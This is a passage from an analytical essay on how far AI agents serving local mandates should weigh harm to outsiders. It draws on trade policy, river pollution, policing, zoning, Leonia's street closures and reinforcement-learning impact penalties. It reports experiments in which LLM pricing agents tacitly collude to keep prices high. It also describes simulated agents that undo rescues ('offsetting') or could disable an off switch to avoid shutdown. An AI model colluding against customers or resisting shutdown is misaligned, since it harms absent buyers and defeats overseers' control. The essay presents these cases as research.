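In November the administration announced replacement tariffs. According to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026), they range from 15% to 35% and could cover about three-fifths of imports. Rainey's *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (2026) reports a forecast that the average rate will rise from 12% to nearly its earlier level of more than 14%. The administration says other countries build too many factories and flood the world with cheap goods, which harms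 American producers. Each side accuses the other of gaining at its neighbours' expense, and an agent that weighed outside harm would have to decide how far to believe them.

### The weight that countries give to foreigners

Tariffs also show something like *w* in practice. A large country could profit from high tariffs on goods whose foreign sellers would cut their prices in response. If it keeps those tariffs low, it is acting as if the sellers' income mattered to it. Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025), in *A World Trading System For Whom?*, applied this reasoning to 28 trading partners and more than 5,000 products, using tariffs from 2001. On average, countries acted as if they valued a dollar for a foreigner as much as 75 cents for one of their own residents.

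Treaties and the fear of retaliation would produce the same tariffs as concern for foreigners, so Adão and colleagues call the result "as-if" altruism. Countries that gave others a high weight also tended to receive a high weight themselves. In the paper's model, every country would lose if it dropped the weight it gives others to zero and they did the same to it.

So good rules can make a selfish country behave almost as though it gave harm to foreigners a high weight, which supports leaving outside harms to other institutions. But such behaviour can change quickly. Pujolas and Rossbach made a similar calculation for the United States and found a weight above 1 before 2019 and below zero by late 2025, as though harm to foreigners had become a benefit. They warn that the number may also reflect political pressures and costs missing from their model. Even so, the weight clearly fell, and an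 agent whose restraint came only from the rules around it could change just as fast.

### Devaluation in the 1930s

Central banks have local mandates too, typically to keep prices stable and employment high in their own country. When one cuts interest rates, the country's currency usually falls, which lets its exporters undercut foreign rivals. Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, described the effect of American rate policy on Brazil's currency as part of a "currency war". But lower rates also lead people at home to spend more, including on imports, so the overall effect on other countries can be positive or negative.

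The devaluations of the 1930s had long been a standard example of beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs re-examined them in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985), comparing ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. Industrial output generally recovered faster in the countries that let their currencies fall further.

Under the gold standard, a central bank had to back its money with gold at a fixed price. Devaluing raised the price of gold in local currency, so the same gold could back more money and interest rates could fall. Eichengreen and Sachs concluded that each devaluation hurt other countries, because the devaluing country took trade from them and didn't expand its money supply enough to make up for it. But if all of them had devalued together, every country could have had more money and lower interest rates while exchange rates stayed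 about the same, so wider devaluation would have sped up the recovery.

Tariffs work the opposite way, doing more harm as more countries adopt them. An agent with a strict limit on harm to neighbours would have kept its country on gold, when the better course was to devalue and encourage the neighbours to follow. To tell the two cases apart, an agent has to consider what would happen if every country did the same, as well as how its own action affects others.

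### When spillovers need no coordination

Korinek (2017), in *Currency wars or efficient spillovers?*, identifies the three conditions under which countries that look after only themselves leave nothing for cooperation to improve.

| Condition | How it can fail | What cooperation can do |
|---|---|---|
| No country exploits its influence over world prices | A large importer sets a tariff to make foreign goods cheaper | Get it to act as a small country would |
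| Each country has the tools to manage its dealings with the others | A country cannot limit an inflow of foreign money that destabilises its banks | Have the lenders' countries limit the outflow |
| International markets work properly | Nobody pays for pollution that crosses a border | Make polluters face the cost |

When all three conditions hold, one country's policy affects others only through world prices, so the usual argument for ignoring price harms applies to governments as well as to shoppers and firms. The argument holds even if each country's own economy is badly flawed. Korinek notes that it also covers other settings with two layers of decision-makers, such as firms and their workers. It could therefore plausibly cover AI agents and their principals.

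The result is *efficient* in the narrow sense that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A fall in the dollar might ruin a Brazilian exporter and still be efficient in this sense. Korinek's theorem doesn't address the objection that the exporter is poor, or did nothing to deserve the loss.

Korinek also shows that violations can be hard to detect. For any policy that exploits a country's power over prices, someone can construct a domestic aim that would justify the same policy. Observers therefore generally cannot infer a government's motives from its actions, and there is no obvious reason this would be easier with an AI agent that sets prices or tariffs.

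### Rules for central banks

Others are less confident that the conditions hold. In *International Rules of the Monetary Game*, Mishra and Rajan describe an older view that each country would do what was best for the world by doing what was best for itself, but they argue that the world has since changed. When interest rates are already very low, another cut may do little to raise spending at home and work mainly by weakening the currency, which moves demand from one country to another without creating much new demand.

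Raghuram Rajan dealt with such effects from abroad as governor of India's central bank from 2013 to 2016. The World Economic Forum's *Why the global economy needs new rules* (2016) describes the proposal as a traffic-light system. Policies that do little harm abroad would be rated green, those a country should use only temporarily orange, and those it should always avoid red. Central banks would have to follow the rules but, according to a summary on VoxEU, would not have to coordinate. The ratings would include later effects, so a policy that hurt a neighbour this year could still be green if it eventually brought that neighbour enough trade.

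This is a kind of harm limit, with an allowance for emergencies. Its weak point is the rating, because economists disagree about whether a given interest rate cut helps or hurts other countries, and a government whose policy got a red light would dispute the model behind it. Korinek's approach avoids scoring every policy, but somebody still has to judge whether its conditions hold.

Rajan had suggested more modestly in 2014 that large central banks could keep their domestic mandates but read them more broadly, taking into account how other countries would react over time. That leaves *w* at zero and lengthens the horizon, as in the repeated tariff game. It would be an easy change to make for an AI agent, since the principal would give up nothing. But it protects only outsiders who can retaliate, which a town downstream of the queues cannot do.

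Cooperation can also make things worse. Kenneth Rogoff's *Can International Monetary Policy Cooperation Be Counterproductive?* (1985) considers central banks tempted to create surprise inflation because it temporarily raises employment. If one bank does this alone, its currency falls and imports become more expensive, and the added inflation at home discourages it. If the banks expand together, exchange rates don't move, so that deterrent disappears. Workers and employers expect this and agree on higher wages in advance, so inflation rises but employment doesn't.

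Rogoff's result depends on the central banks being unable to commit to low inflation. If they can commit, cooperation may well help. But the central banks in the model do take each other's interests into account, and this leaves the public worse off because nobody involved represents the people who set wages.

### AI agents that keep prices high

Something similar happens when AI agents set prices for competing firms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents each set prices for one firm over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

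The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, the price at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. When the instructions repeated that profit came first, the firms together earned close to what a single owner of both could have made. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price would usually sell more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The main runs used GPT-4, and Fish and colleagues found that the results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

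These agents did not care about each other. Their written plans expressed worry about price wars, and when Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. The agents also tended to cut prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's rise. The same threat of retaliation keeps trade open between selfish countries. In the tariff game it benefits the citizens of both sides, but here it benefits two firms at the expense of customers, who have no agent in the game.

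Agents would do the same damage if each deliberately gave weight to its rival's profit and none to customers. The experiment's demand formula makes it possible to calculate the effect. Each item costs $1 to make, and buyers' gain is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

| Weight on the rival's profit | Price | Both firms' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
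| 0 | $1.47 | $44.6 | $71.5 | $116.1 |
| 0.5 | $1.71 | $61.4 | $49.9 | $111.3 |
| 1 | $1.92 | $67.5 | $32.7 | $100.2 |

When the agents give full weight to each other's firms, the firms gain about $23 a round and their customers lose about $39. The highest possible total is $117.6, which requires selling at cost. Two agents that compete, each considering only its own firm, come within $1.50 of that total.

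Counting only some outsiders is more dangerous because an agent is likely to count the ones it can see. A pricing agent sees its rival's price every round but receives no information from the customers who went without. Agents can also harm customers without setting prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell ended up dividing the markets between them.

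None of this shows how often AI agents keep prices high in real markets, which have more sellers, new entrants and customers who shop around. But Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

### Where a weight of zero is safe

Suppose an agent buys chairs for one school. It can push for the lowest price without considering the sellers' profits, because the sellers can refuse and sell to someone else, and the school is far too small to affect the market price. If the agent also weighs the sellers' profits, it mostly moves money from pupils to furniture firms.

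By contrast, an agent that buys milk for half the supermarkets in a country can lower what every dairy farmer earns by holding back its orders, much as the large country did with coffee. Farmers then produce less milk, including some that was worth producing. Such an agent needs to give weight to harms outside its mandate, or be constrained by a limit or a regulator.

The town's signal agent fails Korinek's conditions for another reason. Drivers in the queue have no market in which to refuse the delay or charge for it. The town's size makes no difference, since even a very small town with one badly placed junction can hold up a whole region.

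Local governments can also waste money when they lack a policy tool. If two towns have no power to charge through traffic, for example, each may spend money on barriers and diversions that only push the same cars back to the other. Both would save money by agreeing to stop, even if neither cared about the other's residents.

The hardest case to spot is an agent that has many copies, each serving a small client. One corner shop cannot change the market price of bread, so its pricing agent looks as harmless as the school's. But if 1,000 corner shops use the same agent, and every copy has learned to avoid price wars, the copies may together act like one very large seller. No single shopkeeper would notice, and each copy could truthfully report that it had served only its own client.

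## Whether harm moves across borders: rivers, policing and zoning

Korinek's conditions for leaving countries to themselves resemble an older argument about towns and provinces. In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates set out the *decentralization theorem*, which holds that local governments should provide a public service when central provision would save no money and the service has no effects across local boundaries. Koethenbuerger explains in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) that the argument also assumes a central government would treat every place alike, because it knows less than local governments do about what residents want and what services cost.

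In a simple version of Koethenbuerger's model, two towns each pay for their own parks. A town's residents get a benefit of θ ln *G*, where θ is how much they care about parks and *G* is their own town's spending plus a share *s* of the neighbour's, because people also visit the parks next door. In this example, θ is 6 in one town and 4 in the other. A town choosing for itself spends until another dollar brings its own residents only a dollar's worth of benefit. The central government picks the single amount for both towns that gives them the largest combined gain. The table's figures are in millions of dollars.

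| Share that crosses the line, *s* | Towns choose separately | One amount for both | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 5.0 each | Separate, by 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 and 2.9 | 5.0 each | Separate, by 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 and 1.3 | 5.0 each | One amount, by 0.52 |

With no spillover, local choice gives each town what it wants, while the uniform amount gives one town too little and the other too much. As *s* rises, each town relies on its neighbour's parks and ignores the benefit of its own parks to visitors from the neighbour, so the towns spend less than would be best for them jointly. Central provision becomes better once *s* passes about 0.23. Koethenbuerger found that with other benefit formulas, a larger spillover can sometimes widen the advantage of local choice. This happens only where local choice is already better, so there is still only one value of *s* at which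 central provision overtakes it.

The usual remedy is a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of each town's costs, and a larger share where more of the benefit goes to outsiders. Even a selfish town then builds enough parks. A charge for every hour of outside delay would work the same way on a signal agent with *w* at zero. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) also describes models in which towns reach a good result unaided, for instance by paying one another to prevent unwanted migration, but it treats these as exceptions.

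The assumption of uniform treatment looks weaker for AI agents than for ministries. A regional agent with every town's traffic data could time each town's signals differently. If it had all the information the towns' own agents had, it could copy their choices, so it would never have to do worse than they do. The case for separate agents would then rest on residents' control over them and on any information the regional agent still lacks.

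*Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* recommends assigning each service to the lowest level of government whose area includes both its benefits and its costs. For the signal agent, that means a mandate wide enough to cover the whole queue. Applying this rule requires knowing how far an effect travels, which researchers have measured for rivers, crime and housing.

### Pollution near the downstream border

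A county that lets sewage into a river 50 kilometres above its downstream border pollutes 50 kilometres of its own water. If the sewage enters one kilometre above the border, nearly all the damage falls on the next county. We would therefore expect counties that care mainly about their own residents to tolerate more pollution as the river nears the border, with the steepest increase in the last stretch.

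Finding more pollution near borders would not prove this, because factories might cluster there for other reasons, such as cheap land. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, addressed this problem by using changes in Brazil's municipal borders. Lenient rules and generous federal subsidies encouraged districts to break away and form their own municipalities. Between 1988 and 1996 the number of municipalities rose from 4,124 to 5,507, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026). A stretch of river in the middle of a municipality could therefore be just upstream of a border a few years later. Lipscomb and Mobarak tracked pollution at the same places as the borders changed, allowing each place its own trend, and found that pollution rose toward the downstream border, as the theory predicts.

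When a jurisdiction splits, the new border creates another stretch of river where pollution mostly harms people on the other side. Splits can also improve local services, so they don't necessarily make a river dirtier overall. Dividing a region's traffic among more signal agents would involve the same trade-off. Each agent would be better tuned to its streets, but more junctions would lie just inside a boundary.

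Under the US Clean Water Act, the federal government can authorise a state to run its own pollution programme, which shifts authority to a lower level without changing any borders. Sigman (2005) examined whether authorised states free ride by letting pollution pass to states downstream. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between monitoring sites, so a naturally muddy river would not count against the state upstream. In the working-paper version, Sigman (2004) estimated that water quality was 4% worse downstream of authorised states, at a cost of $17 million a year.

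That is a small sum for a whole country. By Oates's reasoning, state control would still be worthwhile if rules suited to each state's conditions were worth more than $17 million a year to residents. An agent with a low *w* might cause similarly modest losses, though the average is a poor guide to the losses of people who live just downstream of a state line.

Two further studies suggest that the damage comes from spillovers rather than from local governments being worse at their job. Sigman's *Decentralization and Environmental Quality* (2007) compared countries and found that decentralized ones had more of a river pollutant that travels far. Their pollution also varied more from place to place, as Oates would expect if local governments were following local tastes. Hatfield and Kosec's *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* compared American metropolitan areas.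 Areas may have many local governments for reasons that also affect pollution, so the study used only the differences in number that came from natural topography. Areas with more governments had dirtier air, which lowered house values by at least 3%. Local drinking water, whose quality matters mainly to the town that supplies it, did not follow this pattern.

### Crime next to patrolled streets

A river carries pollution only downstream, whereas people choose where to go. When police concentrate patrols on *hot spots*, the few places with the most crime, offenders may commit crimes nearby instead. But crime may also decrease nearby, perhaps because offenders don't know where the patrols stop. Criminologists call this *diffusion of benefits*, a term that Ron Clarke and David Weisburd coined in 1994.

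Most of the research suggests that the benefits usually spread to surrounding areas. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction*, reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, although the average effect was small. Where researchers had measured the surrounding areas, those areas tended to benefit too. Another review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, notes that displacement is rarely total even when it occurs.

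Bogotá acted on that consensus in 2016, with different results. Blattman, Green and colleagues (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Even on the streets with the most crime, the direct effects were modest, and in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. In their 2019 working paper, Blattman and colleagues reported that the two policies together could not have reduced total crime by more than 2–3%.

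Displacement is easy to miss. Suppose patrols prevent two crimes a month on one street, and each of the ten streets around it gains 0.2 crimes a month. Nobody watching any one of the ten would notice, yet the total has not changed. Comparing the patrolled street with its neighbour can make displacement look like success. If patrols cut crime from 10 to 8 on one street and push it from 10 to 12 on the next, the patrolled street has four fewer crimes than its neighbour, although the two streets still have 20 in total. The town's signal agent would make the same mistake if it judged its plan by comparing its own roads with the next town's.

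Small studies may therefore have missed some displacement, but that probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Cities and policing methods differ, and the Bogotá estimates were imprecise.

Whether crime moves also seems to depend on the type of crime. In Bogotá property crime moved most readily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. The working paper reported suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. Blattman and colleagues think a thief with a lasting motive will look for another street, whereas a crime of passion, once a patrol prevents it, may not happen elsewhere. A programme that moves a hundred thefts and prevents one killing is well worth having, but an agent that counted only incidents would badly undervalue it.

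An agent therefore can't assume that its actions at home harm people next door. Suppose a police agent could prevent 10 burglaries in its own district but wrongly expects the plan to cause 12 more next door. If *w*, the weight it gives to outside effects, is 1, it scores the plan at −2 and rejects it. If burglaries next door would in fact have fallen by 3, the agent has missed the chance to prevent 13. An agent with *w* at zero would have chosen correctly, since giving more weight to an estimate with the wrong sign only makes the decision worse. Where there are no measurements, people's motives are a rough guide to whether harm will move. Commuters held at the town line still have to get to work, so most will wait or find another road, while people out for a drive may stay at home.

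### Housing limits and the people they keep out

Zoning harms some outsiders by preventing them from becoming residents, which was the builders' complaint against Livermore. If a city with well-paid jobs permits few new homes, rents there rise and some workers who would have moved in stay where they are. Others settle in nearby towns and push up rents there. The higher rents are a price effect, in which landlords gain what tenants lose. But nobody gains the output that is lost when workers are kept out of the city. If someone who would have produced $80,000 a year there produces $60,000 elsewhere, $20,000 of output is lost each year.

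In *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, Hsieh and Moretti (2019) modelled how workers would have spread across 220 US metropolitan areas if productive places such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area had allowed more building. They concluded that housing limits had lowered the country's economic growth by 36% from 1964 to 2009. They also calculated that relaxing the rules in three productive cities would have raised GDP by 3.7%.

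These famous figures have not held up well. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found several large miscalculations in the article, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the errors, as Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation* recounts. Greaney (2026) published a more damaging critique, *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, in the same journal as the original. Greaney tried to reproduce the 3.7% gain but found that the model as specified predicted a loss, and traced the discrepancy to errors in the computer code. The results also depended on whether people were counted individually or in thousands. After Greaney altered the model to remove that dependence, relaxing the rules raised output by about a hundredth as much as Hsieh and Moretti had reported.

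Hsieh disputes this. According to Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023), he responded to an earlier version of the critique by saying it ignored economy-wide adjustments that make the choice of unit irrelevant. His response did not address the alleged coding errors, so for now the 3.7% seems a poor basis for policy.

The gain in output depends heavily on how many people would move. As a rough calculation, if 5% of workers moved to places where they produced 20% more, output would rise by about 1%. If only 0.2% moved, it would rise by 0.04%, which is close to Greaney's figure. A council's agent can avoid much of this argument by asking a narrower question, such as how many households one zoning rule would turn away and how much more they would have to pay to live elsewhere. But if estimates of a harm differ by a factor of 100, better measurement will improve the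 decision more than debating whether *w* should be one half or one.

### Leonia's closed streets

A navigation app serves drivers, so the people who live along its shortcuts fall outside its mandate. Leonia, New Jersey, is about two miles from the George Washington Bridge, which more than 140,000 vehicles cross each day. Its police chief, Thomas Rowe, complained that apps sent drivers by faster routes without necessarily considering where those routes went, the Butler Eagle reported. The borough's mayor, Judah Zeigler, said a jam at the bridge could raise traffic on one local road from 4,000 vehicles a day to 12,000.

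In January 2018 Leonia closed 60 side streets to through traffic for nine hours a day, with a $200 fine for violations. Residents and people with business in the borough could still use the streets, and the main roads stayed open to everyone. Traffic inside Leonia improved, according to The Press Group's *Concerns over Leonia road closures*, though some shop owners there said they lost customers.

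Neighbouring towns disagreed about how the closures affected them. Englewood councilman Michael Cohen told CBS New York, in *'I Totally Changed My Life'*, that two dozen cars with no other reason to be there had come down one street in ten minutes. Residents said a three-minute trip now took 45 minutes. Without a count from before the closures, Cohen's figure doesn't show how much traffic Leonia had diverted. Rowe replied that Englewood residents were free to use the road in question.

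Fort Lee had warned that the plan might push congestion its way (SSTI, *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?*, 2018). But its mayor said before the closures began that the two towns had worked together to prevent this (News 12, *Leonia officials to close side roads to GWB to non-residents*, 2017). A month into the closures, Zeigler said Fort Lee seemed "happy" with less traffic and two other neighbours had no complaints. Zeigler also acknowledged that Leonia had told nearby police departments but not the mayors (Olohan, *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*). The closures may have helped one neighbour and hurt another, in which case a single figure for "outside harm" would hide who was hurt.

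Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who commuted through Leonia, sued. "If every town did what Leonia did, it would be absolutely ridiculous," she said, according to BTPM (2018). Another town, Weehawken, had already adopted a similar ban.

The state's transportation department joined the case, and in August 2018 the court struck down the closures. Judge Bariso explained in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018) that New Jersey requires the state's approval for any local traffic rule that affects a state road, and that Leonia had not obtained it. The regulations cover any restriction within 500 feet of a state highway, and any restriction farther away that backs traffic up to within 500 feet of one. A town must also notify its neighbours before adopting a rule that affects their roads. New Jersey therefore already has a form of escalation with a measurable trigger, although only the state, not the neighbouring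 towns, can block a plan.

The court based its ruling on the missing approval, so it did not have to decide how much traffic had moved. Judge Bariso did compare the harms when Leonia asked to keep its closures in force while it corrected the paperwork. He thought the many drivers passing through would suffer more from the closures than Leonia would from losing them, since residents had only to leave a few minutes earlier. In effect, he counted outsiders alongside residents, but without any figures.

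Leonia passed revised rules, this time notifying its neighbours first. The state rejected them as invalid on their face, relying on a 1955 opinion by its attorney general. In *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), the appeals court sent the matter back because the state had not examined the borough's evidence. The state examined it and rejected the rules again. It found that the closures would create more traffic problems and hazards, and that Leonia was still relying on a study from 1998. Its own traffic counts did not show that the rush-hour congestion came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. The appeals court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

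If the state's counts were right, Leonia had burdened its neighbours to solve a problem with a different cause. An agent considering such a plan should check that it will help at home before weighing that benefit against the harm to outsiders. The case also gives a rough idea of how long outsiders may wait for protection. The first closures stood for about seven months, even though the state had clear authority over Leonia and used it.

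## Whether an agent can measure side effects: impact penalties

An agent measuring its side effects has to compare the world with what it would have been otherwise, as anyone judging Leonia's closures had to. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built this comparison into *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. They wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to list, such as a broken vase. Their methods work fairly well in small simulated worlds, but most of them measure what the agent could still do afterwards, which is a poor indicator of what its neighbours have lost.

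Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

*r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts and *s*′ is the baseline. The *deviation measure*, *d*, turns the difference between the two states into a number, and β sets how much that number matters.

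Suppose a robot loses 2 points of reward by walking round a vase and gains 50 by making an omelette, and breaking either the vase or the eggs adds 5 to *d*. With β at 1, the robot walks round the vase and still breaks the eggs. With β at 0.1 it breaks the vase, and with β at 20 it doesn't cook. Unlike a harm limit, the penalty no longer prevents the damage when the task's reward is large enough.

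### What to compare the world with

An obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it. Eating the dish changes the world permanently, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and agents with the more sensitive deviation measures did so. Similarly, a signal agent with this baseline might try to stop the next town from closing one of its own roads.

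The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. In several of the simulations, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

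The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing at this step. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this fails too. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In this case, we would want the agent to offset the effect of opening the door.

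Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. For traffic signals, inaction might mean leaving every light at its present colour. If that would delay outsiders by 5,000 hours a week, plan A, which delays them by 1,400, would count as saving them 3,600 hours compared with inaction. The town's present timings are a better baseline, but somebody has to choose to use them.

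### Three ways to measure the change

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so if the agent has to break one of a hundred vases, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest.

*Relative reachability* looks at every possible state instead. Krakovna and colleagues define *R*(*s*; *x*) as γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from *s* to *x*, where γ is at most 1, taking the average if chance plays a part. The penalty is the average, over all states *x*, of

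max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Suppose there are 100 states, γ is 1, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. Pushing a box into a corner leaves only 70 reachable, for a penalty of 0.30, while pushing it sideways leaves 95 reachable, for a penalty of 0.05. In a simulation of this choice, agents penalized using relative reachability pushed the box sideways, while agents penalized using the simpler measure pushed it into the corner, regardless of the baseline used.

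*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and calculate *Q*ᵢ, the most reward it could still earn on goal *i* after an action. The penalty is

λ · Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

where λ plays the part of β. If doing nothing leaves two goals worth 10 and 6, and an action changes them to 7 and 8, the penalty is λ times 5/16. The gain of 2 counts as well as the loss of 3. Turner and colleagues had a safety reason for this. An agent about to be shut down could do more of almost everything if it disabled its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would let it.

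Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing a rescue and interfering with a moving pallet. When it could plan using a model of its surroundings, it passed all five tests, although its extra goals were random. An agent using relative reachability failed the off-switch and rescue tests. Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and its indifference to gains, and expect it would pass with their choices for both.

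Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the penalty in a much larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. With a single extra goal, the penalised agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects that an unpenalised agent did, depending on the task. It earned less reward on one of the four tasks and as much or more on the others. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

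The *future-tasks* method starts from the idea that side effects matter because we may want something else from the same surroundings later. Krakovna and colleagues pay the agent a bonus for keeping possible later tasks within reach. In a world without chance, the bonus is proportional to

Σ *F*(*i*) · γ^max(*n*ᵢ, *n*′ᵢ)

where *F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the present state, and *n*′ᵢ is the number it would need if it had done nothing so far. With γ at 0.9, a task that takes 5 steps now and would have taken 2 adds 0.59 times its probability. So does one that takes 2 now and would have taken 5, so the agent gains nothing by making tasks easier than they would have been. A task that inaction would have made impossible adds nothing, which removes the reason to grab the sushi.

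The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per attempt.

| Agent | Takes sushi | Breaks vase | Traps box | Traps boxes in a two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewarded for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

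The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. The neural network could handle it, but the agent still trapped about one box per attempt.

### The agent's options and other people's losses

All three methods measure what the *agent* could do next. Suppose plan A's queue forms every morning and clears by noon. Once it clears, the agent can set its signals in every way it could before, so relative reachability with γ at 1 gives plan A no penalty, although drivers have lost 1,400 hours. If the agent deletes an obsolete timing plan that it cannot restore, it receives a penalty even though no driver will notice the change.

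The agent's options can still be a reasonable proxy for other people's interests when everyone uses the same things. A robot that breaks factory equipment, for example, limits both its own future work and the workers'. The proxy is weaker for people outside the agent's jurisdiction. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that distant effects may not show up in the values their method compares.

Adding a goal such as "keep the next town's main road moving" would not solve this. The penalty would depend on whether the agent *could* still keep the road moving, so an agent that could clear the queue at any time, but never did, would receive a very small penalty.

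Later work takes more account of other people's interests. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) proposes counting an action's effects on the agency of everyone it touches. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the agent's own values with outside evaluators' scores, and raise the penalty after a bad outcome and lower it after an acceptable one. One evaluator could represent the next town. However, the penalty grows with any difference from the score of a cautious default, so the agent would be penalised as heavily for a plan that evaluator much preferred as for one it strongly disliked. Penalties aimed at harm can also work on language-model agents. When Choudhury and colleagues penalised favours that hurt the absent team, the harmful share fell by nearly half, to 24.1%, and the total number of favours fell slightly.

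### Putting other people's values into the reward

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) made the change most relevant to a local mandate by having the agent work with the *value functions* of others. A value function *V*(*s*) gives how well someone can expect to do from state *s* onward. The agent has a list of possible value functions, each with a probability *P*(*V*). These functions can represent different people or different guesses about one person.

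When the agent finishes its task, it receives its own reward times α₁, plus α₂ times a score for how it has left things for others. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. They offer three versions of the score, where *s*₀ is the starting state:

- average: Σ *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s*)
- worst case: the lowest *V*(*s*) among all value functions with a probability above zero
- harm only: Σ *P*(*V*) · min(*V*(*s*), *V*(*s*₀))

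Suppose the signal agent has an eastern and a western neighbour, each with probability one half, and both coefficients are 1. We count hours saved or lost, starting from zero.

| Plan | Town | East | West | Total, average | Total, worst case | Total, harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | +300 | −100 | **100** | −100 | −50 |
| Y | 0 | +50 | +50 | 50 | **50** | 0 |
| Z | +20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

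Each version leads to a different plan. The harm-only version gives no credit for helping outsiders, so a gain in the east cannot make up for a loss in the west. But as Alamdari and colleagues recognise, it still lets the agent delay the western town's drivers on one road if the agent speeds them up enough on another.

Another version gives each person or group its own coefficient. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, they lose 1 point per step, and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. If the first agent gives her a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden. At 1, it walks around. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces Bob to take the longer path.

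Keeping Bob out saves Alice 20 points. The first agent values that saving at 20 with a coefficient of 1 but at 200 with a coefficient of 10, which explains the fence. The agent also gives Bob's losses the same weight as its own, but his extra steps are too few to change the result. A very high weight on one outsider can therefore hurt another.

In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) suggest giving larger coefficients to whoever would otherwise end up worst off, or letting the members of a group vote on its values.

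### A small coefficient and a large gain

Alamdari and colleagues' main numbers come from a simulated workshop. Two agents each have to collect wood, a hammer and a key, build a box in a factory and leave, but there is only one key. The second agent follows a fixed routine. The first learns how to act while counting the second's reward, multiplied by α₂, at every step.

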